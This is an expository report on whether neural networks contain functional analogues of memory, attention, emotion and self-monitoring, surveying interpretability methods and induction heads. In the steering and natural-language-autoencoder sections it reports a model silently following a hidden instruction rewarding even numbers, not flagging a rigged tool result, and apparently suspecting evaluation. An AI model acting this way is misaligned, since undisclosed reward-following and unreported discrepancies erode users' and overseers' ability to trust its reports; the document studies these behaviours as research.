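# Functional analogues of memory, attention, emotion and self-monitoring in neural networks

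## What counts as a functional analogue

A functional analogue is a structure inside a neural network that plays a role like that of a psychological capacity such as memory, attention, emotion or self-monitoring. The structure can be a single component, a set of components working together, or a pattern in the numbers that pass through the network. The definition does not depend on what the structure is made of or whether the network feels anything. Most of the research concerns language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Candidates so far include components that find an earlier stretch of text and copy what followed it, and internal representations of emotion concepts that alter a model's behavior.

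Some of the disagreement over such findings is about words, but the claim that a component plays the role of memory can also be factually wrong. To see why it might be, readers need a rough idea of how the network works and a fairly precise definition of a role.

### How a transformer language model works

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that at first encodes only the token's identity and its position in the text. Each layer then reads that vector and adds to it. The running total at each token position is the residual stream, which *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes as a communication channel that all the components share.

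Two sorts of component do the adding. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the present one. A feed-forward layer, also called an MLP layer, transforms the vector at one position without any access to the others. In the text "The keys to the cabinet", a head at the position of "cabinet" might bring over the information that the subject is plural, so that the model can predict "are" rather than "is". In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

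$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h$ is the residual stream and the notation leaves out a rescaling step. Since every step is an addition, the stream at any layer equals the initial vectors plus everything that components have written since. This is a great convenience for research, because it lets an investigator single out what one component contributed.

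An attention head computes three shorter vectors at each position, which go by the names query, key and value. The match between the query at the present position $t$ and the key at an earlier position $t'$ fixes how much the head takes from there:

$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head adds up the values using these weights and, after one more matrix multiplication, writes the result into the stream. A feed-forward layer expands the vector at each position into a much longer one, passes each number through a simple non-linear function, and compresses the result. Roughly, heads move information between positions, while feed-forward layers transform it and often supply stored facts. Whatever a component writes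 remains available to all later ones, so components in distant layers can work together. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a given behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines it as a sparse part of the whole graph of components.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to prediction. At the end of the pass, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write a sentence, it picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Activations are the numbers the network computes during a pass, and they differ with every input. The weights are set during training and stay fixed in ordinary use. The word "memory" can therefore refer to information about the past held in the weights or in the activations on the current text.

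A base model has learned only to predict text, from an enormous collection of it. Developers then train it to act as an assistant, using far less data and often human judgements of its answers, to produce a post-trained model. The distinction matters for any psychological claim because a structure that already exists in the base model cannot have come from assistant training. The base model already has to predict the words of frightened, forgetful or angry people, since its training text contains a lot of their writing.

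### What a functional role is

Functionalism is the view that what makes something a particular mental state is its role, meaning what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. Block's *What is functionalism* illustrates this with a machine that has two states. When the machine receives a 1 in the first state, it outputs "Odd" and switches to the second. When it receives a 1 in the second state, it outputs "Even" and switches back. These relations completely define the two states, so the machine could be made of cogs or transistors. On this view, pain is whatever disposes a creature to say "ouch", distracts it, makes it wonder whether it is ill, and so on.

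*The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975; first published in 1967) gives the classic argument that pain is more likely a functional state of the whole organism than a physical-chemical state of the brain. A table could specify the functional state by giving, for each state and each set of sensory inputs, the probabilities of the next state and of each motor output. If pain were a brain state, mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to share one physical state whenever they are in pain, and no creature incapable of pain could be in that state. The same would have to hold for hunger and every other psychological state. The brain-state theory would therefore be false if an octopus and a mammal shared even one psychological state that had a different physical basis in each, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that there is one.

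Putnam saw that fitting a machine table was too weak a condition, since everything fits some such table under some description. For pain he also required something like a preference ordering, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage. These conditions apply to whole organisms and do not transfer to a single component of a network.

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) gives a more useful account for parts, on which a part has a function relative to an explanation of something the containing system can do. More exactly, $x$ functions as a $\phi$ in system $s$, relative to an analysis of the capacity of $s$ to $\psi$, just in case $x$ can $\phi$ in $s$ and the analysis adequately explains the capacity to $\psi$ partly by appeal to that fact. For example, an assembly line can make a product because each station does its own task in a certain order, and a station's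 function is the task that figures in this explanation. Similarly, the heart's function is to pump, because pumping helps explain how the circulation carries food and oxygen, while the noise the heart makes does not.

Cummins added that such an analysis is more interesting the simpler the parts are than the whole, the more they differ in kind from it, and the more their organisation contributes to the result. Pointing to a component that "recalls names" explains almost nothing about how a network recalls a name. It is more informative to identify one attention head that marks which token came before and another that searches for the mark.

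Marr (1982), writing about vision, distinguished three levels for understanding an information-processing machine. The computational theory covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. Representation and algorithm concern how it does so, and the hardware is what physically carries the process out. A cash register adds because combining prices requires addition. It may use Arabic numerals and carry digits from right to left, and a child with a pencil may follow the same procedure with very different equipment. Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely, so two systems can agree at one level and differ at the next. Anyone claiming an analogy therefore has to specify the level at which it holds. A network and a person might both retrieve a past episode but do it by procedures with nothing in common.

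Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argued that function itself limits what can perform it, so roles do not transfer freely between materials. Besides firing, neurons exchange diffusing gases and other chemical signals, the supporting cells around them take part, and the brain's metabolism is closely tied to its signalling. If the role of a mental state includes all of this, very few things besides a brain can fill it. The argument is strongest against claims to reproduce a whole mental life. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about narrow capacities under restricted conditions, and cites artificial networks as relatively successful alternative realisations. Whether a language model has a functional analogue therefore depends on how much detail the role includes. A transformer might fill the role "keeps an item available for later steps", but very likely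 not "does what human working memory does, in full detail".

### Four kinds of likeness

A network can resemble a person in behaviour, functional organisation, physical mechanism or experience, and evidence for one similarity is often weak evidence for another.

The inference people make most readily is from a system's behaviour to its internal organisation. Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments, predicts people's choices well, and its makers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call the inference from such a match to a human-like mechanism the ascription fallacy. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, but by different mechanisms. The researchers gave other language models a description of the structure of a standard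 decision task, without training them on it, and obtained a fit to human choices comparable to Centaur's. A good fit therefore cannot show whether Centaur works as a person does. Da Pelo and colleagues blame the fallacy on functionalism, by which they mean the doctrine that only inputs and outputs count. Putnam's functionalism was stricter, because it also included the relations among internal states in a functional role. "Functional" has this stricter sense in "functional analogue".

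Likeness of physical mechanism is easy to deal with, because nobody claims it: chips that multiply matrices share little with cells that release transmitters.

Experience is harder. Block (1995) distinguished two meanings of "consciousness". A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with tasting or being in pain. It is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. To illustrate how a state might be access-conscious without being phenomenally conscious, Block imagined a patient who has lost part of the visual field. Real patients of this kind say they see nothing there, but can often guess correctly between a few options. The imaginary patient has learned to guess without being prompted by anyone else, so knowledge of what is there simply comes to mind and can guide thought and speech,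 without any visual experience. Block's example of the reverse is someone deep in conversation who notices at noon that a drill has been hammering outside for some time. Block thought this person had been hearing the noise all along without having access to it.

Access is a functional notion, so researchers can look for it in a network as they would for any other role. Phenomenal consciousness, as Block conceives it, is not functional. He thought it at least conceivable that a robot could perform the same computations as a person but have no experience, though he granted that this is very controversial. A functionalist following Putnam would answer that a complete enough match of organisation is pain. The findings about language models do not settle this dispute, because they concern single roles and fall far short of a complete match. Self-monitoring alone does not settle it either. Block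 borrowed the example of an ordinary laptop, which can scan its own states, though nobody thinks it is conscious for that reason.

### What the name "memory cell" proves

Engineers have long given psychological names to parts of networks. Before transformers, the leading networks for text were recurrent: they took in one symbol at a time and carried a state forward. The most successful type, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, has units called memory cells. At each step the new content of a cell is

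$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g,$$

where $g$ is the candidate new content, $\odot$ multiplies element by element, and the gates $f$ and $i$ take values between zero and one. With the "forget gate" $f$ near one, the cell keeps what it has; with $f$ near zero, it starts afresh.

The equation shows what a cell could do. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015) examined what cells did in networks trained to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. One cell counted down the length of the line. Another switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on for about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100. In the gated recurrent unit, a related design meant to carry past state forward, the first layer seemed hardly to use that state.

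Statisticians have a stricter notion of long memory, in which the influence of the past fades so slowly that its total is infinite. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Do RNN and LSTM have Long Memory?*, proved that an LSTM running on its own output, with its forget gate bounded below one, lacks long memory because it forgets exponentially fast. Greaves-Tunnell and Harchaoui (2019), in *A Statistical Investigation of Long Memory in Language and Music*, tested trained networks, including LSTMs, and found that none reproduced the long-range dependence of the text they had learned from. The quotation cell is consistent with these results, because a value stored with the forget gate fixed at 0.99 would decay exponentially but still keep about a tenth of its size after 230 steps, enough to track a quotation. Whether the cells "have memory" depends on which role one means and on what they learned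 to do in training, not on their name. Cummins set designers' intentions aside for the same reason, since a device meant to prevent accidents may be incapable of preventing any. The same caution applies to "attention" in "attention head", and to *Tracr* (2023), a paper on compiling programs into transformers, which describes the residual stream as "a type of memory".

### Five tests

There is no agreed standard for when a structure in a network deserves a psychological name. This report uses a working standard of five tests, which does not come from any single source.

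- Presence: the information that the role requires is there in the structure's activity.
- Use: changing the structure changes behaviour in the way the role predicts.
- Generality: the result holds in contexts that researchers did not use to find the structure.
- Selectivity: changing the structure affects what the role covers and spares the rest.
- Organisation: its causes, its duration and its competition with other states match the psychological theory of the capacity.

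Presence and use together are close to what Barez and colleagues require of a feature, their term for an internal representation of a concept. Its activation must predict the concept and causally affect the concept's expression. Presence alone is weak evidence, since a network can contain information that it never uses. Selectivity also matters, because disabling a component can abolish a function that the component does not itself perform, as when cutting the power to a computer stops it from retrieving files.

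Comparing the organisation of two structures means comparing how they achieve something rather than what they achieve. Failures are often more informative than successes here because, as Marr noted, different algorithms break down in different ways when pushed to their limits. Marr and a colleague devised two algorithms for combining the images from the two eyes. Both implemented the same computational theory, but experiments on human perception ruled out one as the brain's own and favoured the other.

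The quotation cell does better on some tests than on others. It passes on presence, and it has some claim to generality because it worked on quotations longer than the training window. Karpathy and colleagues' evidence is a record of the cell's values as the network processed text. This leaves use and selectivity open, because the network may close its quotations using some other mechanism. In organisation, a switch that stays on until a closing mark arrives resembles a bookkeeping device more than anything in the psychology of memory. A structure can also pass the first four tests and fail the fifth, as a cash register would if the capacity in question were a child's arithmetic and the register used a different procedure from the child's.

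*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) instead gives whole systems a single score based on three dimensions: how far they implement the mechanisms that a cognitive theory posits, how wide a range of phenomena they cover, and how closely their performance, including errors and timing, matches that of people. The first dimension closely resembles the test of organisation and shares a difficulty with it. Where psychologists disagree about what a capacity is, as they do about emotion, the same structure can match one theory's account of how the capacity is organised but not another's. When Donvito and Lieto assessed models of analogy and metaphor, they had to draw their requirements from two rival theories, because choosing one would have prejudged the result.

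## How researchers look for an analogue inside a network

Presence is the easiest of the five tests because researchers can record every number a network computes. For most of the others, they have to change some of those numbers while the network runs and see how its behaviour changes. Most methods for doing either can produce a convincing result even when there is nothing to find.

### Reading information out of activations

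A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as its input. To build one for anger, a researcher collects passages in which a character is angry and passages in which nobody is, runs the network on each, and records the activation $h$ at a chosen layer and token position. The researcher then fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

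comes out near one for the angry passages and near zero for the rest, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from zero to one. What matters is the accuracy on passages that played no part in the fitting. High accuracy supports presence, and it also supports generality if the new passages differ in kind from the old ones.

A difference-of-means vector serves a similar purpose without any fitting. The researcher averages the activations over each class and subtracts one average from the other to get a concept vector $v$. For new text with activation $h$, the dot product $v \cdot h$ gives a score for the concept.

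Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the average is $(3,1)$ for angry passages and $(1,1)$ for calm ones. The concept vector is the difference between them, $(2,0)$. If individual passages stay close to their class average, a probe can separate the classes by checking whether the first number exceeds 2.

However, a probe can learn a task itself instead of detecting what the network already represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to sort words into 45 parts of speech using representations from ELMo, a language network that predates the widespread use of transformers. For comparison, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. ELMo cannot have represented these tags, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts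 of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer improved accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 percentage points but made the probe far better at memorising, so its part-of-speech score is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two scores "selectivity", though it bears on the test of presence. The gap can also change a conclusion about where a network holds information. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap was larger on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Probes may have scored higher on the first layer only because it makes words easier to tell apart.

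Barez and colleagues still present this comparison as the standard baseline for probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control task is rather trivial and looks nothing like language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but its random tag never varies. Researchers can answer this by designing the control around the shortcut they are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a chain of reasoning would work when patched into another run. Early positions in the chain worked more often than late ones, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes scored higher than the control, by an average of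 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

Control tasks scramble the labels. The other remedy is to scramble the network. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had made so many comparisons without correcting for the number that some were bound to come out positive. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same problem in a worse form, and propose running every analysis again on networks with random weights. If $T$ is the score on the trained network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the scores on $B$ random ones, then

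$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

is a valid measure of how surprising $T$ would be if training had contributed nothing.

Researchers compared probes on BERT, an early transformer, with probes on 100 random versions of it. When the task was to tell whether a film review was positive, probes on every layer of the trained network did clearly better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those on the random versions. A random network still gives each word its own vector, and words such as "terrible" probably carry most of the information. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks. In a third experiment, researchers tried to read latitude and longitude from the names of places in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The model's word vectors accounted for about 45% of the variation before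 any layer processed them. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers seem to add some information about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

### Information that is present but unused

Even a probe that survives both controls leaves open whether the rest of the network does anything with the information. Return to the concept vector $(2,0)$, and suppose that the next stage computes its output by multiplying the two numbers in the activation by the weights $(0,1)$ and adding the results. The output is 1 for angry passages and 1 for calm ones. Adding the concept vector to a calm activation gives $(3,1)$, and the output changes by

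$$(0,1)\cdot(2,0) = 0.$$

The network contains the information but does not use it. If the output weights were $(0.5, 1)$ instead, the same addition would raise the output from 1.5 to 2.5, a change of 1. The probe is equally accurate in both networks because it does not use the output weights.

In real networks the corresponding experiment is steering. The researcher replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ at one or more layers while the model runs, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and compares the output with what the model writes without the change. If the output changes as predicted, that supports use, and if the same change occurs in contexts unlike those that supplied the vector, that supports generality. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour, as the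 example suggests. Concept injection is steering with an added question about whether the model notices anything.

Steering can mislead because a hard enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes. A vector may also just make a particular word more likely. To guard against these problems, researchers can try several strengths, check that the text stays coherent, and compare the result with random vectors. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They asked the model for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Steering from "reward" towards "penalty" made odd answers more common and worked better than a random vector,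 and every answer was still a number. The edit behind the vector only replaced "reward" with "penalty", so the vector is unlikely to have worked by promoting particular numbers. The set-up is fragile, though. Small changes to the prompt alter the model's behaviour, and the experiment did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

### Removing a part

Ablation is the reverse of steering. A researcher sets the output of a component to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and looks for what stops working. To ablate a direction, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

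$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v},$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the concept vector scaled to length one. In the example this turns $(3,1)$ into $(0,1)$. With output weights $(0,1)$ nothing happens, and with $(0.5,1)$ the output drops from 2.5 to 1. Zero is an odd value for a number that normally lies between 1 and 3, so it is often safer to substitute the average, 2. Both classes then give an output of 2, and the only thing lost is the difference between them.

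If ablating a part removes one behaviour and leaves others intact, this is evidence that the network uses the part for that behaviour and that the part's role is selective. But a part can be necessary for a behaviour without having much to do with it. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed how badly this inference can go wrong in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, which applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated chip from an early games console. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and engineers understand it completely. Its "behaviours" were starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

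Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped every game from starting. The other 385 were each needed for some games but not others, and some of these affected only one game. These transistors belong to simple circuits, such as ones for adding binary digits, which any program may use, so it would be a mistake to follow the usual logic and conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is specific to that game. Recording activity was no more reliable. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, though they had no direct role in setting it.

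Jonas and Kording note that a chip differs from a brain, and it also differs from a language model, but researchers could easily make the same faulty inference about an attention head whose removal stops a model from recalling names. Three games were too few to establish selectivity, and each used too much of the chip to isolate a single operation. Jonas and Kording suggest choosing tasks that do isolate one, and trying out methods on systems that people already understand. For transformers, programs compiled with *Tracr* can serve as those systems. To claim that a component is selective, researchers also need to show that performance holds up on a broad set of unrelated tasks.

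Ablation can also miss components that matter. Suppose that two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy an input $X$ that is 0 or 1, and that the output is 1 if either of them is. Removing only $A$ or only $B$ changes nothing, even though the output depends entirely on the two of them. Méloux and colleagues use this example to show that several explanations can fit the same data perfectly. Whether we assume that $A$ produces the output, that $B$ does, or that both do, we predict the output correctly for every input. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable. A richer set of interventions does help. Removing $A$ and $B$ together eliminates the behaviour, and forcing $A$ to 1 when the input is 0 shows that $A$ alone can drive the output. Ablation can mislead in a similar way in language models, where later components sometimes take over when an earlier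 one fails, which researchers have called the hydra effect.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Activation patching disturbs a network less than ablation does, because the new value is one the network produces in normal operation. For example, a researcher can run a model that correctly completes both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" on the first sentence, store the activation of one component, and substitute it for that component's activation when running the model on the second. If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for recalling the location. Patching provides evidence of use, and it also provides some evidence of selectivity if the two inputs differ in only one respect, since the swap leaves everything else unchanged. Causal tracing, which researchers use to locate stored facts, is a variant of activation patching.

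Often the interesting unit is a direction within a component. To patch only along $\hat{v}$, the researcher changes the activation on input $B$ to match the activation on input $A$ in that direction and leaves the rest untouched:

$$h_B' = h_B + \big(\hat{v}\cdot h_A - \hat{v}\cdot h_B\big)\,\hat{v}.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that patching along a direction can create the effect it appears to discover. This can happen in the two-number network with output weights $(0,1)$. Its first number differs between angry and calm passages but does not affect the output. Its second number affects the output but equals 1 for both classes. Patching from the angry average $(3,1)$ into the calm average $(1,1)$ along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ adds $(1,1)$, so the activation becomes $(2,2)$ and the output rises from 1 to 2. The network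 then appears to use the difference between anger and calm, although without the patch it gives the same output for both. The output changes because the patch uses the difference in the first number to change the second.

Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands something to someone, where the correct next word is "Mary". An automatic search found a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. To detect the problem, they split the direction into a part that the layer's output weights pass on and a part that the weights cancel, then patched only the part that is passed on. In the two-number network, that part is the second number, which is the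 same for both classes, so the effect disappears. They also found that patches in the residual stream were less prone to the problem than patches inside feed-forward layers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed the search method, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check also rejects good directions. They took a toy network that copies its input through a single working hidden unit, where everyone agrees on the right direction. Patching along that direction changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching along only the part that the output weights pick up gives 1.8. They also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. Patches in its feed-forward layers produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, whereas the model gets the original task right 91.6% of the time, and they read this as a failure to find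 anything. Their toy example shows that failing the check is not proof of an illusion. But patching alone is still not enough, because a researcher also needs to show that the component carries the relevant difference to the output when nobody is interfering with it.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The test of organisation requires more than showing that a structure matters. Researchers can get part of the evidence by tracking a concept's reading from token to token to see what triggers it and how long it lasts. To support a claim about the procedure itself, they need to compare the network with an explicit algorithm, and causal abstraction is the leading framework for doing so.

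Suppose a network is given two pairs of items and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. One possible algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. A researcher who suspects that the network works this way looks for a part of its activations that represents "the first pair match", replaces that part with its value from another input, and checks whether the network's answer is the one the algorithm would give after the same swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the two answers agree. A network that scores 100% behaves, under these interventions, exactly as if it were running the algorithm.

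Before any of this can begin, the researcher needs a rule for translating activations into the algorithm's variables. Most studies allow only linear rules, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the method is empty. By their theorem, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, on four further conditions:

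- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- no layer discards information about the input;
- every output is reachable from every layer;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Most real language models come close enough to meeting the proof's conditions. The proof works because a complex enough translation rule can do all the computing itself.

Proving that such a rule exists does not show that it can be found from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some rules. On the matching task, flexible rules reached over 80% accuracy with networks with random weights. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, they reached 100% with language models with random weights. Flexible rules also aligned the algorithm with two small trained models that had failed to learn the task. Linear rules, by contrast, came close to a perfect match only in the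 fully trained model, and their accuracy rose as the model improved at the task.

In practice, researchers can address this problem by keeping the translation rule simple, reporting how the score changes as the rule becomes more complex, and running the same analysis on random networks. But a linear rule will miss information that networks encode non-linearly, and there is good evidence that they encode some information this way. Sutter and colleagues offer no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Any finding that a network has the organisation that a psychological theory requires therefore depends on an assumption about how the network encodes information.

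### Searching without a concept in mind

In all of these methods the researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids this by splitting activations into features that nobody has named. It is a small network with one very wide hidden layer, trained to reproduce its input:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest feature values and sets the others to zero, so the autoencoder has to rebuild each activation from a few features. Researchers usually have a language model read the passages where a feature is most active and label the feature with what they have in common. They score the label by testing how well a language model can use it to predict which tokens activated the feature. A well-labelled feature is evidence that the network represents what the label describes, and researchers can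 then steer with the feature or ablate it to test whether the network uses it.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether good scores for an autoencoder's labels mean that it has found something the network learned. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the labels scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each word received a new random vector every time it appeared.

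The trained and random models differed in the kind of features they contained. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, which suggests more abstract features. In the random models it stayed low, because many features responded to only one token or a handful. Heap and colleagues conclude only that the usual scores cannot show whether autoencoders find anything of interest in trained models. A feature labelled "anger" may therefore be a detector for the word "angry". Before making a psychological claim about such a feature, a researcher should compare with random networks and also test the feature on passages that convey anger without naming it.

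Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, trace how features contributed to a single response. The method estimates how strongly each feature influenced later features and the final output, using gradients, which measure how much a small change in one quantity would affect another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to investigate an error Claude Opus 4.6 made while solving an arithmetic problem with a calculating tool. They had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The graph showed that the model had worked out an answer before it called the tool, and that a feature for "ends in 91" then outweighed one for "ends in 92".

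A graph like this gives evidence about use and organisation because it shows an order of steps. But it covers only one prompt, the strengths of its connections are estimates, and any faults in the features affect the graph too. Before treating it as a mechanism, a researcher should ablate or steer the important features and check whether the same pattern appears on other prompts.

### Descriptions in plain language

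The newest of these methods produces sentences. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for making

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

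small, where AR is the reconstructor. Nothing in this formula requires the description to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries in which another Claude model imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in a text. At this stage the pair typically recovered 30–40% of the variation in activations, and by the end of training 60–80%. The J-lens also turns activations into words, though by a different method.

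In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, adjusted other details to match, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" about half the time. They made the vector for "penalty" in the same way. Editing descriptions can provide evidence that the model uses a concept, while reading them provides evidence only that the concept is present.

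Descriptions often confabulate, meaning that they contain false statements about the text in front of the model. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat throughout training. Anyone can catch these errors by checking the text, but a statement about what the model intends or suspects can't be checked that way. The verbaliser is a full language model and could infer more than the activation contains. This is a serious worry for emotion or self-monitoring, because a model that has processed a great deal of writing about people, and whose training began with summaries of imagined thoughts, might describe an inner life whether or not the activation encoded one.

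Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend relying on themes more than details, and on claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because both are more often true. The descriptions sometimes suggested that Claude suspected it was being evaluated when it had not said so. The researchers could not observe this suspicion directly, so they tested the claim by changing things that ought to affect it. These descriptions appeared more often in evaluations than in ordinary use. They did not become more common when the researchers rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, and sometimes became rarer. They also became more common when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested, and less common when they steered it away. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something real, but it does not show that they measure how strongly the model suspects anything.

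The method also requires a lot of compute. It takes about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so analyzing even one conversation becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. Probes and sparse autoencoders need far less compute to run at scale.

### The order of a careful study

A careful study would begin by writing down the functional role and what it predicts, including which behaviours should change and which should not. The next step is exploration. Sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders suit this step well because researchers can use them to find candidates that nobody had thought of. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploration from their statistical demands because its purpose is to generate hypotheses. The exemption ends once a candidate appears, and the texts used to find it should not be reused as evidence for it.

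The researcher would then build a difference-of-means vector or a linear probe for the candidate and test it on new texts that do not name the concept, with control labels and random networks for comparison. This takes relatively little effort and eliminates many candidates before the more laborious work begins. Next, the researcher would try steering at a range of strengths, with random vectors for comparison, and then ablation and patching. Steering shows what a structure can do when it is manipulated, but ablation and patching are better guides to what it does in normal operation. If ablation has no effect, the researcher should look for backup components before concluding that the structure is unused.

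Researchers need to repeat the same interventions in unfamiliar contexts to test generality, and on a wide range of unrelated tasks to test selectivity. It is worth asking whether the structure is organised as a psychological theory predicts only after these tests. That comparison needs a simple translation rule chosen in advance and at least one rival algorithm. A candidate that fails it may still be a real and useful part of the network, but one that works differently from its psychological namesake.

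## Recalling earlier text: induction heads and episodic memory

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict whatever followed it. For example, if a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". Researchers understand induction heads better than almost any other component of a language model, and have compared them in detail with episodic memory, a person's memory for particular past events.

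### The circuit

Suppose that a text contains the tokens A B, and that the model later reaches a second A. To predict B, an attention head at the second A has to pick out the position of B. It can only do so by matching its query against the keys at earlier positions, and in the first layer the vector at B contains nothing but B's own identity and position. Nothing there indicates that A came before it. The job therefore takes two heads in different layers:

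1. At B, a previous-token head copies the identity of the preceding token into the residual stream, so the vector at B now also carries the mark "preceded by A".
2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches positions marked "preceded by A", and so attends to B.
3. The induction head copies B's identity forward to the second A, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

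The previous-token head marks every position in the same way, so the circuit works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. GPT-2 also seems to have a second version, in which an earlier head at the second A finds the first A and copies its position, and the induction head attends to the token after the first A. Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism grows more complex in larger models with feed-forward layers, but still retrieves tokens by matching repeated stretches of text.

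Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by two kinds of behaviour on repeated random tokens. Prefix matching means attending to the token that came next last time. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, score it by giving the model a sequence of $N$ tokens twice and calculating

$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a(N+k \to k+1),$$

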